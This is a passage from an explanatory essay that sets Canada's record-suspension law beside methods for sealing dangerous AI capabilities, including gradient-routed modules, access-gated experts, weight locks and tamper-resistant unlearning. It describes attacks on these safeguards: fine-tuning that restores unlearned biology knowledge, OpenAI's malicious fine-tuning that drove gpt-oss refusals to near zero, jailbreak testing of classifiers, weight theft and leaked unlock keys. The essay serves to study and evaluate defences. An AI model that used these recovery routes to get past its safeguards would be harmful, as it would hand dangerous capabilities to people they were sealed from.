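The modules must be present from the start of training because the method works by controlling which weights each text can change. When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, it predicts the next word using the core weights and the virology module together. The training program then always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the core weights only some of the time. The other three modules are off and do not change.

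The program always adjusts the core weights when training on general text. Sometimes it also switches on a random module and trains it on the same text, so that the model's general abilities don't depend on which modules are on.

The developer chooses how often sensitive text updates the core weights. In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, about half of the sensitive batches updated them, although the paper's simplified account has them frozen whenever such text appears. Updating the core more often makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of the knowledge outside the module.

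After training, the output of each layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activations entering the layer, and $h_{\text{out}}$ is the activations leaving it. $E_1$ is the core MLP, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is either 1 or 0, and $m_1$ is always 1. With four subjects, $N$ is 5. If $E_2$ is the virology module, the provider can serve a vetted virology laboratory with the switches at (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so that each layer computes $E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + E_2(h_{\text{in}})$. An ordinary user gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which leaves only the core.

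This is the closest technical match to keeping a conviction "separate and apart", because GRAM creates something like a separate file during training.

### How well the modules separate knowledge

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a "compute ratio". They train an ordinary model on all the data and find the point in its training when it predicted text on a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and 0.5 means the tested model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

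A model that was not trained on a subject still scores well above zero, because training on other English text helps it predict the text of, for example, a virology paper. In a small test on children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them. GRAM scored 0.61 with the matching module off. On topics whose module was on, GRAM averaged 0.95 and data filtering averaged 0.96.

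The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each sensitive subject. GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text and on the sensitive subjects, whether their modules were on or off. Data filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, whereas GRAM needed one. Each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, so that one run offers $2^4 = 16$ configurations. The main comparison covered the five with at most one module on.

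In a further test with all four modules on, the model did about as well on virology as with the virology module alone. LoRA, a rival method, trains a small add-on for each subject on top of a model trained on none of them. It matched GRAM in the main comparison but got worse in every category when all four add-ons ran together.

The researchers also tried to recover the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each subject, roughly an eightieth of the original training text on it. GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method, lost most of its effect. This resistance matters for a hosted model if customers can fine-tune the version with the modules off. But the attack was modest, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computing power would restore part of the knowledge even in a model trained on filtered data.

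GRAM did best when many labels were missing. Whoever labels the training documents about virology will miss some in a collection of billions of pages. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. Data filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, so the models learned the sensitive subjects from it anyway. GRAM switched on every module for that text. Its compute ratio on the subjects it was meant to forget was 0.60, against 0.85 for both other methods.

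Their explanation is that once a module has specialised in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from other virology texts, labelled or not. They have not tested this directly. Real labels may also be harder to work with, because a labelling system would probably repeatedly miss the same kinds of document. Roland and colleagues list such uneven errors among the open questions in an article on Anthropic's research blog.

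The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and switching a module off removed more of a larger model's ability, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. However, larger models with a module off were still better than smaller ones at the subject it covered. The widening gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a very large model would be safe with its virology module off.

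Other limits matter as much. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which may differ from how much they could help someone carry out a task. They don't know whether later training to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so much with ordinary biology that no method can separate the two. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

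As with data filtering, a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a request. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the article by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argues that switching the module off would still help, because the user would have to supply a lot of text and the provider could watch for it. That seems right for a hosted model, but the provider would still need filters.

### Controlling which weights run

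Other researchers start from a finished model. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (August 2026), Huang and Singh freeze such a model, add a second pool of private experts to two of its layers, and train only the new pool.

A system outside the model decides whether each request has permission to use the private experts, and nothing in the user's prompt can change its decision. If permission is refused, missing or garbled, the system adds minus infinity to the router's score for every private expert, so the router cannot pick one.

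Huang and Singh tested this with 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated system messages and batches that mixed permitted and forbidden requests. In the 96 cases where the system should have refused access, no private expert ran. They also put an on-off switch on a LoRA add-on of similar size. The add-on still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off, or about 0.04% as often as when it was on. This leak is small, but it shows that a provider should check which weights ran instead of relying on the switch.

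The guarantee applies to an attacker who can write any prompt but cannot change the weights, the permission system, the program that runs the model or the computer it runs on. It would therefore no longer hold if someone else had the weights. It also doesn't cover a permitted user who passes answers to somebody without permission. The Act limits what the swimming club may do with a record in order to prevent similar leaks.

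Huang and Singh do not claim to remove knowledge. The private experts in their tests held extra skill at using software tools, and the frozen model already had some of that skill. Turning on the private experts raised the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of their two models, from 50.7% to 72.0% on one test but lowered it slightly, from 15.0% to 14.4%, on another. Access control worked on both tests, but the private experts helped on only one. To seal a dangerous capability this way, a developer would need to start with a model that lacked it, perhaps through data filtering, and then teach it only to the private experts.

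*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more general scheme. It borrows computer security's principle of least privilege, under which each request should get only the access it needs. A monitor collects information about the request, an allocator chooses a privilege level, and an enforcer limits the computation the model can perform.

To make this possible, they rewrite selected blocks of weights as a sum of simpler pieces, of which the provider can use as many as it likes:

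$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i$$

$W(g)$ is the block of weights at privilege level $g$, and each product $B_i A_i$ is one piece. A low $g$ uses only the first few pieces, and the highest level uses them all. The provider can set $g$ for each request without changing the stored weights, much as the minister can release part of a record and keep the rest sealed.

The evidence so far comes from small models. Rauba and colleagues lowered $g$ in selected parts of a model with half a billion parameters, which reduced its scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. A provider would usually want to remove something much narrower than all of chemistry. The researchers also warn that clever prompts or fine-tuning may recover what the setting suppresses.

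The allocator may be the harder part to get right. In tests on simple puzzles, such as checking whether brackets match, some allocators raised $g$ when the model's answer was uncertain. This avoids using more of the model than an easy puzzle needs, but it would be a bad rule for dangerous subjects, because someone asking a hard question about a pathogen would get more access than someone asking an easy one. For those subjects, $g$ would have to depend mainly on who was asking.

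### What companies restrict now

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is dangerous. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need to know, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul proposes that a provider sort answers into risk categories and ask for verified credentials, such as a post at a recognised research institution, before releasing risky answers.

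AI companies now run roughly similar programmes. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they found one, an older and weaker model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity. Like the vulnerable sector check, each exception covers only the subject the user has a reason to ask about.

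These programmes restrict outputs but leave the knowledge in the model. Fable and Mythos have the same knowledge in their weights, so if the classifiers miss a dangerous request, the full model answers it. Anthropic says that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

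Anthropic also tells users whenever the weaker model has replied. Canadian federal officials, by contrast, are not even allowed to confirm that a suspended record exists. Anthropic is probably right to tell users, because honest users need to know why an answer is worse, but doing so also helps attackers learn which wordings get through.

Later versions work in much the same way. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for vetted security professionals, with "reduced blocking classifiers" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). According to TrustList's product listing *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version released in November is still the same underlying model as its public counterpart. By the end of that month, verified security teams in the US public sector could use it through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber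 defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside Anthropic's.

A clear advantage of restricting outputs is that a provider can change the restrictions quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they caught too many harmless requests. Virology and toxicology stayed blocked. With GRAM, a developer has to choose the subjects before training and could not easily change them two months after release.

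The provider may not have final control over access. According to RUSI, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company shut both models off for every customer because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Later that month, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Secretary had approved this access while Fable 5 remained restricted. Both models later became available again.

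This resembles a Canadian minister's power to approve disclosure on security grounds. But in Canada the secrecy rule and the grounds for an exception were already in the Act, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access because of a letter that arrived three days after the launch.

### What the law adds

The Act sets out in advance who may look behind the seal. Anyone can read which offences the RCMP flags and which organisations may ask about them, and the cabinet has to issue an order to change the list. The ministerial power in section 6(3) is vaguer, but its two grounds are public. RUSI complains that AI companies set their levels of access case by case, and that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. Wybitul proposes that providers publish the credentials they require, so that people could obtain them before they needed access.

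A vulnerable sector check also concerns one applicant and one position, and the club may not use the information for anything else. Access to an unlocked model is much wider, because an approved user can ask thousands of questions on a subject over several months. A provider could follow the Act more closely by approving access for one named project at a time.

Consent is the hardest part of record suspension to transfer to AI. In a vulnerable sector check, the person whom the disclosure may hurt can refuse it. When a provider unlocks virology for a laboratory, the public may be hurt but cannot refuse. The laboratory can agree to be identified and monitored, but this protects other people only if the provider acts on what it sees. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, and logs any staff access to the data. Wybitul acknowledges that checks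 on users reduce their privacy and may exclude people without the right institutional affiliation.

The Act is a weaker model for appeals than its other sections might suggest. A person can reply before the Board refuses or revokes a suspension, but sections 6 and 6.3 give no such right to someone whose record the minister is about to release, or to a club whose request the minister turns down. Huang and Singh think any system of tiered access should have transparent appeals and a legitimate basis for its decisions, and Rauba and colleagues warn that the same technology could support hidden censorship or discrimination. A provider could at least give written reasons for a refusal and have a second person review it. This would matter most to small security firms and to researchers outside rich countries, who may have good reasons for access but few connections.

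The law goes furthest beyond company practice in its penalties. Under section 10, anyone who breaks any provision of the Act commits a summary offence, so a club official who spread the swimming coach's record around the neighbourhood would be committing one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) says that the company may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. A user who has already copied instructions for an attack loses little when the account closes. Other criminal laws may apply if the user carries out the attack, but the Act punishes improper disclosure before anyone acts on it.

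Section 10 also applies to the custodian's own officials, who commit an offence if they reveal a suspended conviction without approval. A usage policy, by contrast, sets rules for customers, so it would give the public no remedy against a provider that unlocked a capability for a customer it had failed to check.

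## Copies the custodian does not control

Access rules and penalties protect a sealed record only if they bind everyone who has a copy. Courts, local police, foreign governments and newspapers may have information about a suspended conviction, but the *Criminal Records Act* binds few of them.

### Court files and foreign databases

The court that convicts someone and the police who investigated keep their own files. The National Parole Board's fact sheet *FACTS* (2000) explains that courts and police forces other than the RCMP come under provincial and municipal legislation, so they don't have to keep pardoned convictions apart from other records. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Record Suspensions (Pardons)* says the same about record suspensions.

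Many provincial, territorial and municipal agencies nevertheless restrict access to their records once they learn of a suspension, according to the Parole Board of Canada. In Quebec, the Board informs the courthouse and the police, and courthouses generally restrict access to their files automatically, according to Éducaloi, a legal information organisation. An agency that is never told of a suspension has no reason to act. The minister's power to call in judicial records partly addresses this, because it applies to anyone who holds such a record.

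That power does not extend beyond Canada. The Parole Board warns that a suspension does not guarantee entry or a visa to another country, and Courthouse Libraries BC notes in its advice on entering the United States that US law does not recognise a Canadian pardon. According to Legal Line, a legal information site, if an American border officer looks up a traveller's conviction before the record is suspended, the information stays in a US computer system. The site says the traveller then needs a special waiver to enter. It carries advertising for a company that sells help with pardons and waivers, so it has some interest in making the problem sound serious, but its account fits the official warnings.

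Once someone else has a copy of a Canadian criminal record, erasing the original may protect the person no better than sealing it. According to committee testimony from May 2019 on openparliament.ca (2019), neither a record suspension nor an expungement prevents the United States from refusing someone entry. At most, a suspension strengthens an application for a waiver.

### Old news in search results

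News reports can also outlast a criminal case. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service's compliance with its obligations* (2025) concerns a person whom police charged after an allegation that the person had not told a sexual partner about their HIV status. The prosecutor stayed the charge soon afterwards. The *Criminal Code* treats proceedings that have been stayed for a year as though they had never begun. But Google searches for the person's name still returned the old articles, most of which didn't mention the stay. The person reported losing job opportunities, and said that a landlord had punched them and shouted that he did not rent to rapists.

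The Commissioner recommended that Google "de-list" the articles, or leave them out of search results for the complainant's name. They would stay on the newspapers' websites, and Google could still show them for other searches. The Commissioner could not use the same law to ask the newspapers to take them down, because it exempts personal information that news organisations use solely for journalism.

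De-listing resembles a record suspension but has much less force. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cannot make binding orders, and Google refused to follow the Commissioner's recommendation to de-list. In August 2026, the Commissioner asked the Federal Court to enforce the recommendation (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Notice of application filed with Federal Court in connection with search engine*, 2026). Google replied that the courts should define any "right to be forgotten" (Karadeglija, The Canadian Press, 2026).

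A victory for the Commissioner might not help people with suspended convictions. This complainant was never convicted, and the Commissioner lists a conviction as a factor in favour of keeping articles in search results. The list does not mention pardons, though it is not exhaustive. Quebec's privacy law does mention them, so a pardoned person may have a stronger case there.

A record suspension is still useful despite these gaps. Someone checking a job applicant usually asks the police for a record check, and few old thefts ever made the news. A newspaper article also contains only part of what was in the court file. Each copy of a model's weights, by contrast, can do everything the original can.

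### Who has the weights

For a suppressed capability, the table sets out four cases, according to where the weights are.

| Where the weights are | Who can undo the suppression | Who would notice | Can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the provider only | The provider's staff | The provider, if it records changes to the weights | Yes |
| With the provider, but customers can fine-tune | Staff and customers | The provider, if it tests each new version | Yes |
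| With a thief | The thief and anyone the thief supplies | Possibly nobody | No |
| Released to all | Anyone who downloads them | Usually nobody | No |

When only the provider holds the weights, users may get past a filter, but they cannot change the weights. The remaining danger comes from the provider's own staff, who could restore the capability or copy the weights. The provider can reduce this danger by requiring two people to approve any change, but outsiders would have to trust it to follow that rule.

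If customers can fine-tune a hosted model, they choose the training data, but the provider runs the training and can keep the resulting weights. The provider can therefore test each new version before the customer can use it. If the test shows that a capability has returned, the provider can delete that version, and the customer keeps only the answers it has already received. This is safe only if the provider tests every version and the test is good enough to find the capability.

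Theft removes these protections. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies such as Google run models inside enclaves, protected areas of computer hardware that outsiders cannot read. An enclave protects a model only while it stays inside. Someone who gets a working copy out can run it, sell it or build it into another product. The provider may discover the theft, but it won't see what the thief does with the weights. If the provider has kept a copy from before the unlearning, perhaps for use in an emergency, the thief may take that one and not need to reverse the unlearning.

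A thief will often want to keep the copy secret, which limits how many people can misuse it, but publication has no such limit. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), points out that adapting an open-weight model or removing its restrictions often costs only a fraction of the original training. People already remove refusals from open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that "uncensored" versions of many of them are publicly available.

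### Why open weights are harder to seal

A record suspension does not seal the copies held by newspapers or American border officers. A developer who suppresses a model's capability and then publishes the weights distributes the sealed material itself, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to restore the capability.

People with the weights can also try to recover an unlearned capability without the developer seeing their failed attempts or learning that one succeeded. They can fine-tune the model for an hour, test it on the public WMDP questions, and start again with different settings if the score is still low. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send every attempt to the provider, which may notice the pattern and close the account.

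Sakamoto and colleagues point out that attackers may cooperate, with one recovering an unlocked model and distributing it to the rest. If recovery cost $20,000 and 5,000 people used the result, that would be $4 each. Making recovery too expensive for an ordinary user is therefore not enough if a single well-funded group is willing to share the model. Criminal records don't have this weakness, because a leaked conviction exposes one person and leaves the hundreds of thousands of other suspended records sealed.

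The developer also cannot repair a weak seal after release. It can publish a better version, but people who want the capability will keep the old one.

### The offence in section 10 and licence terms

Section 10 makes it an offence to break any provision of the Act, so it covers only the duties that those provisions impose. In the Department of Justice Canada's text, some of these duties bind everyone, such as the ban on looking for a vulnerable sector flag without authority. But the rule that keeps suspended convictions secret applies to records held by the RCMP and other federal bodies. A newspaper that leaves an old court report on its website breaks no provision of the Act, so it commits no offence under section 10.

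Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which may forbid harmful uses. Sakamoto and colleagues observe that such licences offer legal protection but "no technical enforcement". Section 10 also lacks technical enforcement, but it is probably more effective than a licence because relatively few people handle suspended records, the government knows who they are, and a person whose conviction leaks has a strong reason to complain. People who download weights may be anonymous, and if one of them privately restores a dangerous capability, nobody has a reason to complain until someone uses it.

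The state prosecutes an offence, but a developer normally has to enforce a licence itself by finding and suing the person who broke it, perhaps in another country. A lawsuit over licence terms is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to build a weapon.

A legislature could make it an offence to restore or distribute a dangerous capability. Like section 10, the offence would apply whether or not a person had agreed to anything, so it would cover people who received a restored copy from a friend. It might deter companies and the websites that host models, because they can be found and fined, but it would do less to deter someone working in secret. The offence would have to require knowledge or intent. Otherwise, a hospital that accidentally restored a capability by fine-tuning a model on its appointment letters would be guilty.

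### Locking the weights

Encryption can protect stored weights, because a thief cannot use them without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the user of an ordinary computer can copy them at that point. The developer therefore has to rely on hardware that hides the weights from the computer's own user. This may suit a hospital that runs a model on approved machines, but it is incompatible with letting anyone download and study the weights.

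Wang and colleagues propose a lock called AdaLoc that would still work if a copy left the protected hardware. It selects the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in each layer, stores their positions and weights as a key, and sets those weights to zero in the copy the owner distributes. An authorised user restores them with the key. On the CIFAR-100 test, a locked model sorted pictures into 100 categories with 1.02% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

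Earlier locks often failed when the owner updated the model. Wang and colleagues avoid this by confining every update to the weights in the key, so that the distributed part never changes. They assume that a thief can inspect and fine-tune the locked copy but has only a limited amount of suitable data, and that nobody breaks the hardware that guards the key. They also cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct the missing weights, but a thief does not need the original weights, only ones that work well enough. They tested the method on image and text classifiers far smaller than today's leading language models.

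AdaLoc disables the whole model, which is useful against theft but defeats the purpose of a public release. A developer who wants to publish weights needs a lock that covers only the dangerous part. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called a tiered language model. It is designed for weights that anyone can download, unlike Huang and Singh's switch for private experts, which works only while the provider controls the weights.

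The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges a small component in one layer for a similar component in another. Together the swaps rearrange about 5% of the weights without changing their values. The model runs as published unless a user applies the key, which turns it into a second model with extra abilities.

The developer has to plan for this from the start, because swapping parts of an ordinary finished model ruins it. In the first stage of training, both arrangements learn from public text. The swappable weights learn only from errors that the model makes in the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage, the developer freezes that 95% and trains the swappable weights on the restricted material, using the loss

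$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta_S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}(\theta_S) + \beta\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_S)$$

Here $\theta_S$ denotes the swappable weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}$ is the keyed model's error on the restricted material. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise the drift.

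El Feghali and colleagues taught a model 400 invented biographies in this way. The model recalled all of them with the key and none without it. They then simulated an attacker who had half of the biographies but not the key. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on that half and tested it on the rest, much as Deeb and Roger did to expose hidden facts. After 100 passes through the data, the model gave no correct answers about the other half, and neither did two comparison models that had never seen any of the biographies. With a partial key, accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps.

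This is a much better result than most unlearning methods achieve, but it comes from a model with 180 million parameters. The researchers tried three kinds of attack and offer no cryptographic proof that others would fail. In the third, they looked for traces of the lock in the weights. A simple detector could partly identify the swappable components, but it couldn't work out how to rearrange them. The fine-tuning test counted only exact answers, so it might have missed a partial leak. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from teaching the public model the subject from other sources.

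Keeping the key secret may be the hardest part. For the study's larger model, with 650 million parameters, the key takes up less than 13 kilobytes, about a few pages of plain text. The researchers present this as an advantage because a small key is easy to distribute, but it is just as easy to leak. If one authorised user posted it online, everyone who had downloaded the model could unlock it, and the developer could not change the lock on their copies. Under this scheme, the developer no longer has to keep the weights to itself, but it has to rely on everyone with the key to keep it secret.

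### Testing a model as though the seal had failed

A developer that expects people to remove a model's safeguards can remove them itself before release and measure how dangerous the model becomes. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models the company released in August 2025, and they call the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability.

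For biology, they also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. They used o3, another OpenAI model, to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

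According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether attackers could bring the model up to the High threshold, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, the company found another open model that already scored as well or nearly as well.

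This is a sounder basis for a release decision than a low score on the finished model. The Parole Board has to estimate whether an applicant will offend again, but a developer that publishes weights can assume somebody will try to restore whatever it suppressed. The study did not test unlearning, because gpt-oss's safeguards were mainly refusal training and some filtering of its training data, but a developer could use the same procedure on an unlearned model.

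The comparison with other open models is less convincing as a general rule. Wallace and colleagues gave it more emphasis than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. They did not apply malicious fine-tuning to the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The larger problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten successive models could each pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, even though the last would be far more dangerous than the first. Open-weight models have improved considerably since August 2025, and by late 2026 the best were only some months behind the strongest hosted models.

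The result also reflects OpenAI's best training methods of 2025. The release is permanent, and people who still have gpt-oss in 2030 will be able to use better methods. Assuming a large budget for the attacker allows for some of this improvement, but nobody knows how large a budget is enough.

### What the law requires before release

The law largely leaves developers to decide whether to publish weights. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids publishing the weights of a powerful model. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose such a risk must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and protect the weights against theft. The California act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing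 catastrophic risks, which must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights.

The AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, the provider can comply by shutting off access. For an open-weight model, the provider can remove the official download and ask other websites to remove their copies, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

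## Making recovery expensive for people who hold the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop people from training them further, but it may be able to make a suppressed capability slow and expensive to recover. The de-listing that Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended to Google would protect people in a similar way, because a determined landlord could still find the old articles but most people would not.

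### Measuring the cost

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to bring a capability back to the level of a reference model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use as their reference a model that learned from the full training data, with nothing filtered out or suppressed. In symbols, the tamper resistance of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$R(\theta) = \min\{\,n : L(\theta_n) \le L(\theta_{\text{ref}})\,\}$$

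Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens of text about the suppressed subject, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's weights. $L$ is the model's loss on other text about the same subject. The recovered share measures how much of a capability returns after a fixed amount of training, whereas $R$ measures how much training is needed to reach a fixed level of recovery.

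Many papers count training steps instead of tokens, which makes their results hard to compare because a step can process any amount of text. A single threshold also leaves out how the model behaves before reaching it. *TamperTest* proposes a "tamper resistance integral" based on the model's behaviour throughout the fine-tuning run.

Both kinds of measurement depend on the skill of the person doing the fine-tuning. A badly run attack makes a weak safeguard look strong, which is roughly what happened with the best-known early method.

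### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first suppressed a model's hazardous knowledge in a way similar to RMU, then trained the model against simulated attackers. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack worked. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that a similar attack would work less well. In simplified notation, the total loss is

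$$J(\theta) = p\,\overline{T(\theta')} + q\,K(\theta)$$

where $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and the bar means an average over the attacks. $T$ is low if the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text. $K$ is low if the model before the attack still handles ordinary text well, and the numbers $p$ and $q$ set the balance.

The choice of $T$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making large errors after an attack, it learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps. Rewarding it for high uncertainty in its next-word predictions eventually impeded the attacker for all 64 steps.

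In the published tests, TAR resisted fine-tuning much better than RMU. Llama 3 8B originally scored 70.5% on the biology part of WMDP. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, the TAR version averaged 35.2% and the RMU version 64.9%. But TAR lowered accuracy on other academic subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better against it than others.

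In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then reran three of the published attacks on the released model, five times each, with random variation between runs. The best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%. Small changes to the training settings made recovery more reliable. They suspect that TAR worked largely by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, and an attacker can avoid that instability.

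Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set also restored most of the score. Since that set should contain none of the hazardous material, TAR had probably sealed the knowledge instead of removing it. The average over 26 attacks was a poor summary of the risk, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Other evaluations rated TAR's resistance more favorably but found that it damaged the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that leading unlearning methods could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning. TAR was the most resistant of the eight methods tested, with the model scoring 36% on the biology questions after the most effective attack. However, the model's text was often not fluent, and the model scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original.

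In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, rather than unlearning methods. They attacked 21 open-weight models, searching for the best settings for each attack and counting only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model became highly compliant with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 is full compliance, TAR reduced the worst result for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the general test, against 0.45 for the ordinary one, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection.

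### Avoiding what attackers restore

RepSelect, a method by Sondej and colleagues, avoids unlearning along directions that fine-tuning and ordinary text also use, so that later training is less likely to reverse the unlearning.

The procedure begins with a temporary LoRA add-on, which the researchers train on the forget set to bring the unwanted material to the surface. They then go through the forget set once and record how each block of weights would have to change to make that text less likely. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions that dominate these changes. RepSelect shrinks the $k$ strongest of them according to

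$$x_i' = \frac{s_k}{s_i}\,x_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, k)$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of the block's incoming activations that lies along direction $i$, and $x_i'$ is what remains of it. $s_i$ is the strength of that direction, and $s_k$ is the strength of the weakest of the $k$ directions. A direction 50 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 2% of its size, while everything outside the $k$ directions stays as it was. The researchers normally use 512 directions and treat the block's output side in the same way. They then change the weights in a single step and discard the add-on.

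They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including NPO and RMU, on three models and five sets of unwanted material. Three sets covered knowledge (of biological hazards, cyberattacks and real people) and two covered behaviour (flattering the user and encouraging animal abuse). After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on related material and measured the probability it gave to unwanted answers that were not in the fine-tuning data. In all 15 combinations of model and material, the drop in probability that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best other method, with a median of 10 times.

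The large ratio is partly due to NPO and RMU hardly lowering the probability of the biology answers in Llama 3.1 8B before they had to stop. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount. The comparison is still useful to a developer who wants to keep the rest of the model intact.

The absolute results also vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability per token of the correct biology answers was 0.017 after RepSelect and rose only to 0.033 under fine-tuning. For animal abuse, it rose from 0.128 to 0.178, only about 13% below the original model's level. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token makes a full 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely than in the original model ($0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$). But this applies to one exact wording, and a model might give the same harmful advice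 in other words.

The researchers also designed an attack that exploits knowledge of how RepSelect works. It recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they tested it on only two models and two of the datasets.

Their main test shows what one fixed attack recovers, not how much training full recovery would take, so it doesn't measure $R$. For biology, the attacker made ten passes through 282 short texts. Someone with a large collection of virology papers could train for much longer.

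### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi measure $R$ directly and intervene much earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Their method, DETER, filters the unwanted subject out of the training data, then uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. At regular intervals, the training program pauses ordinary training and takes one or more steps of gradient ascent:

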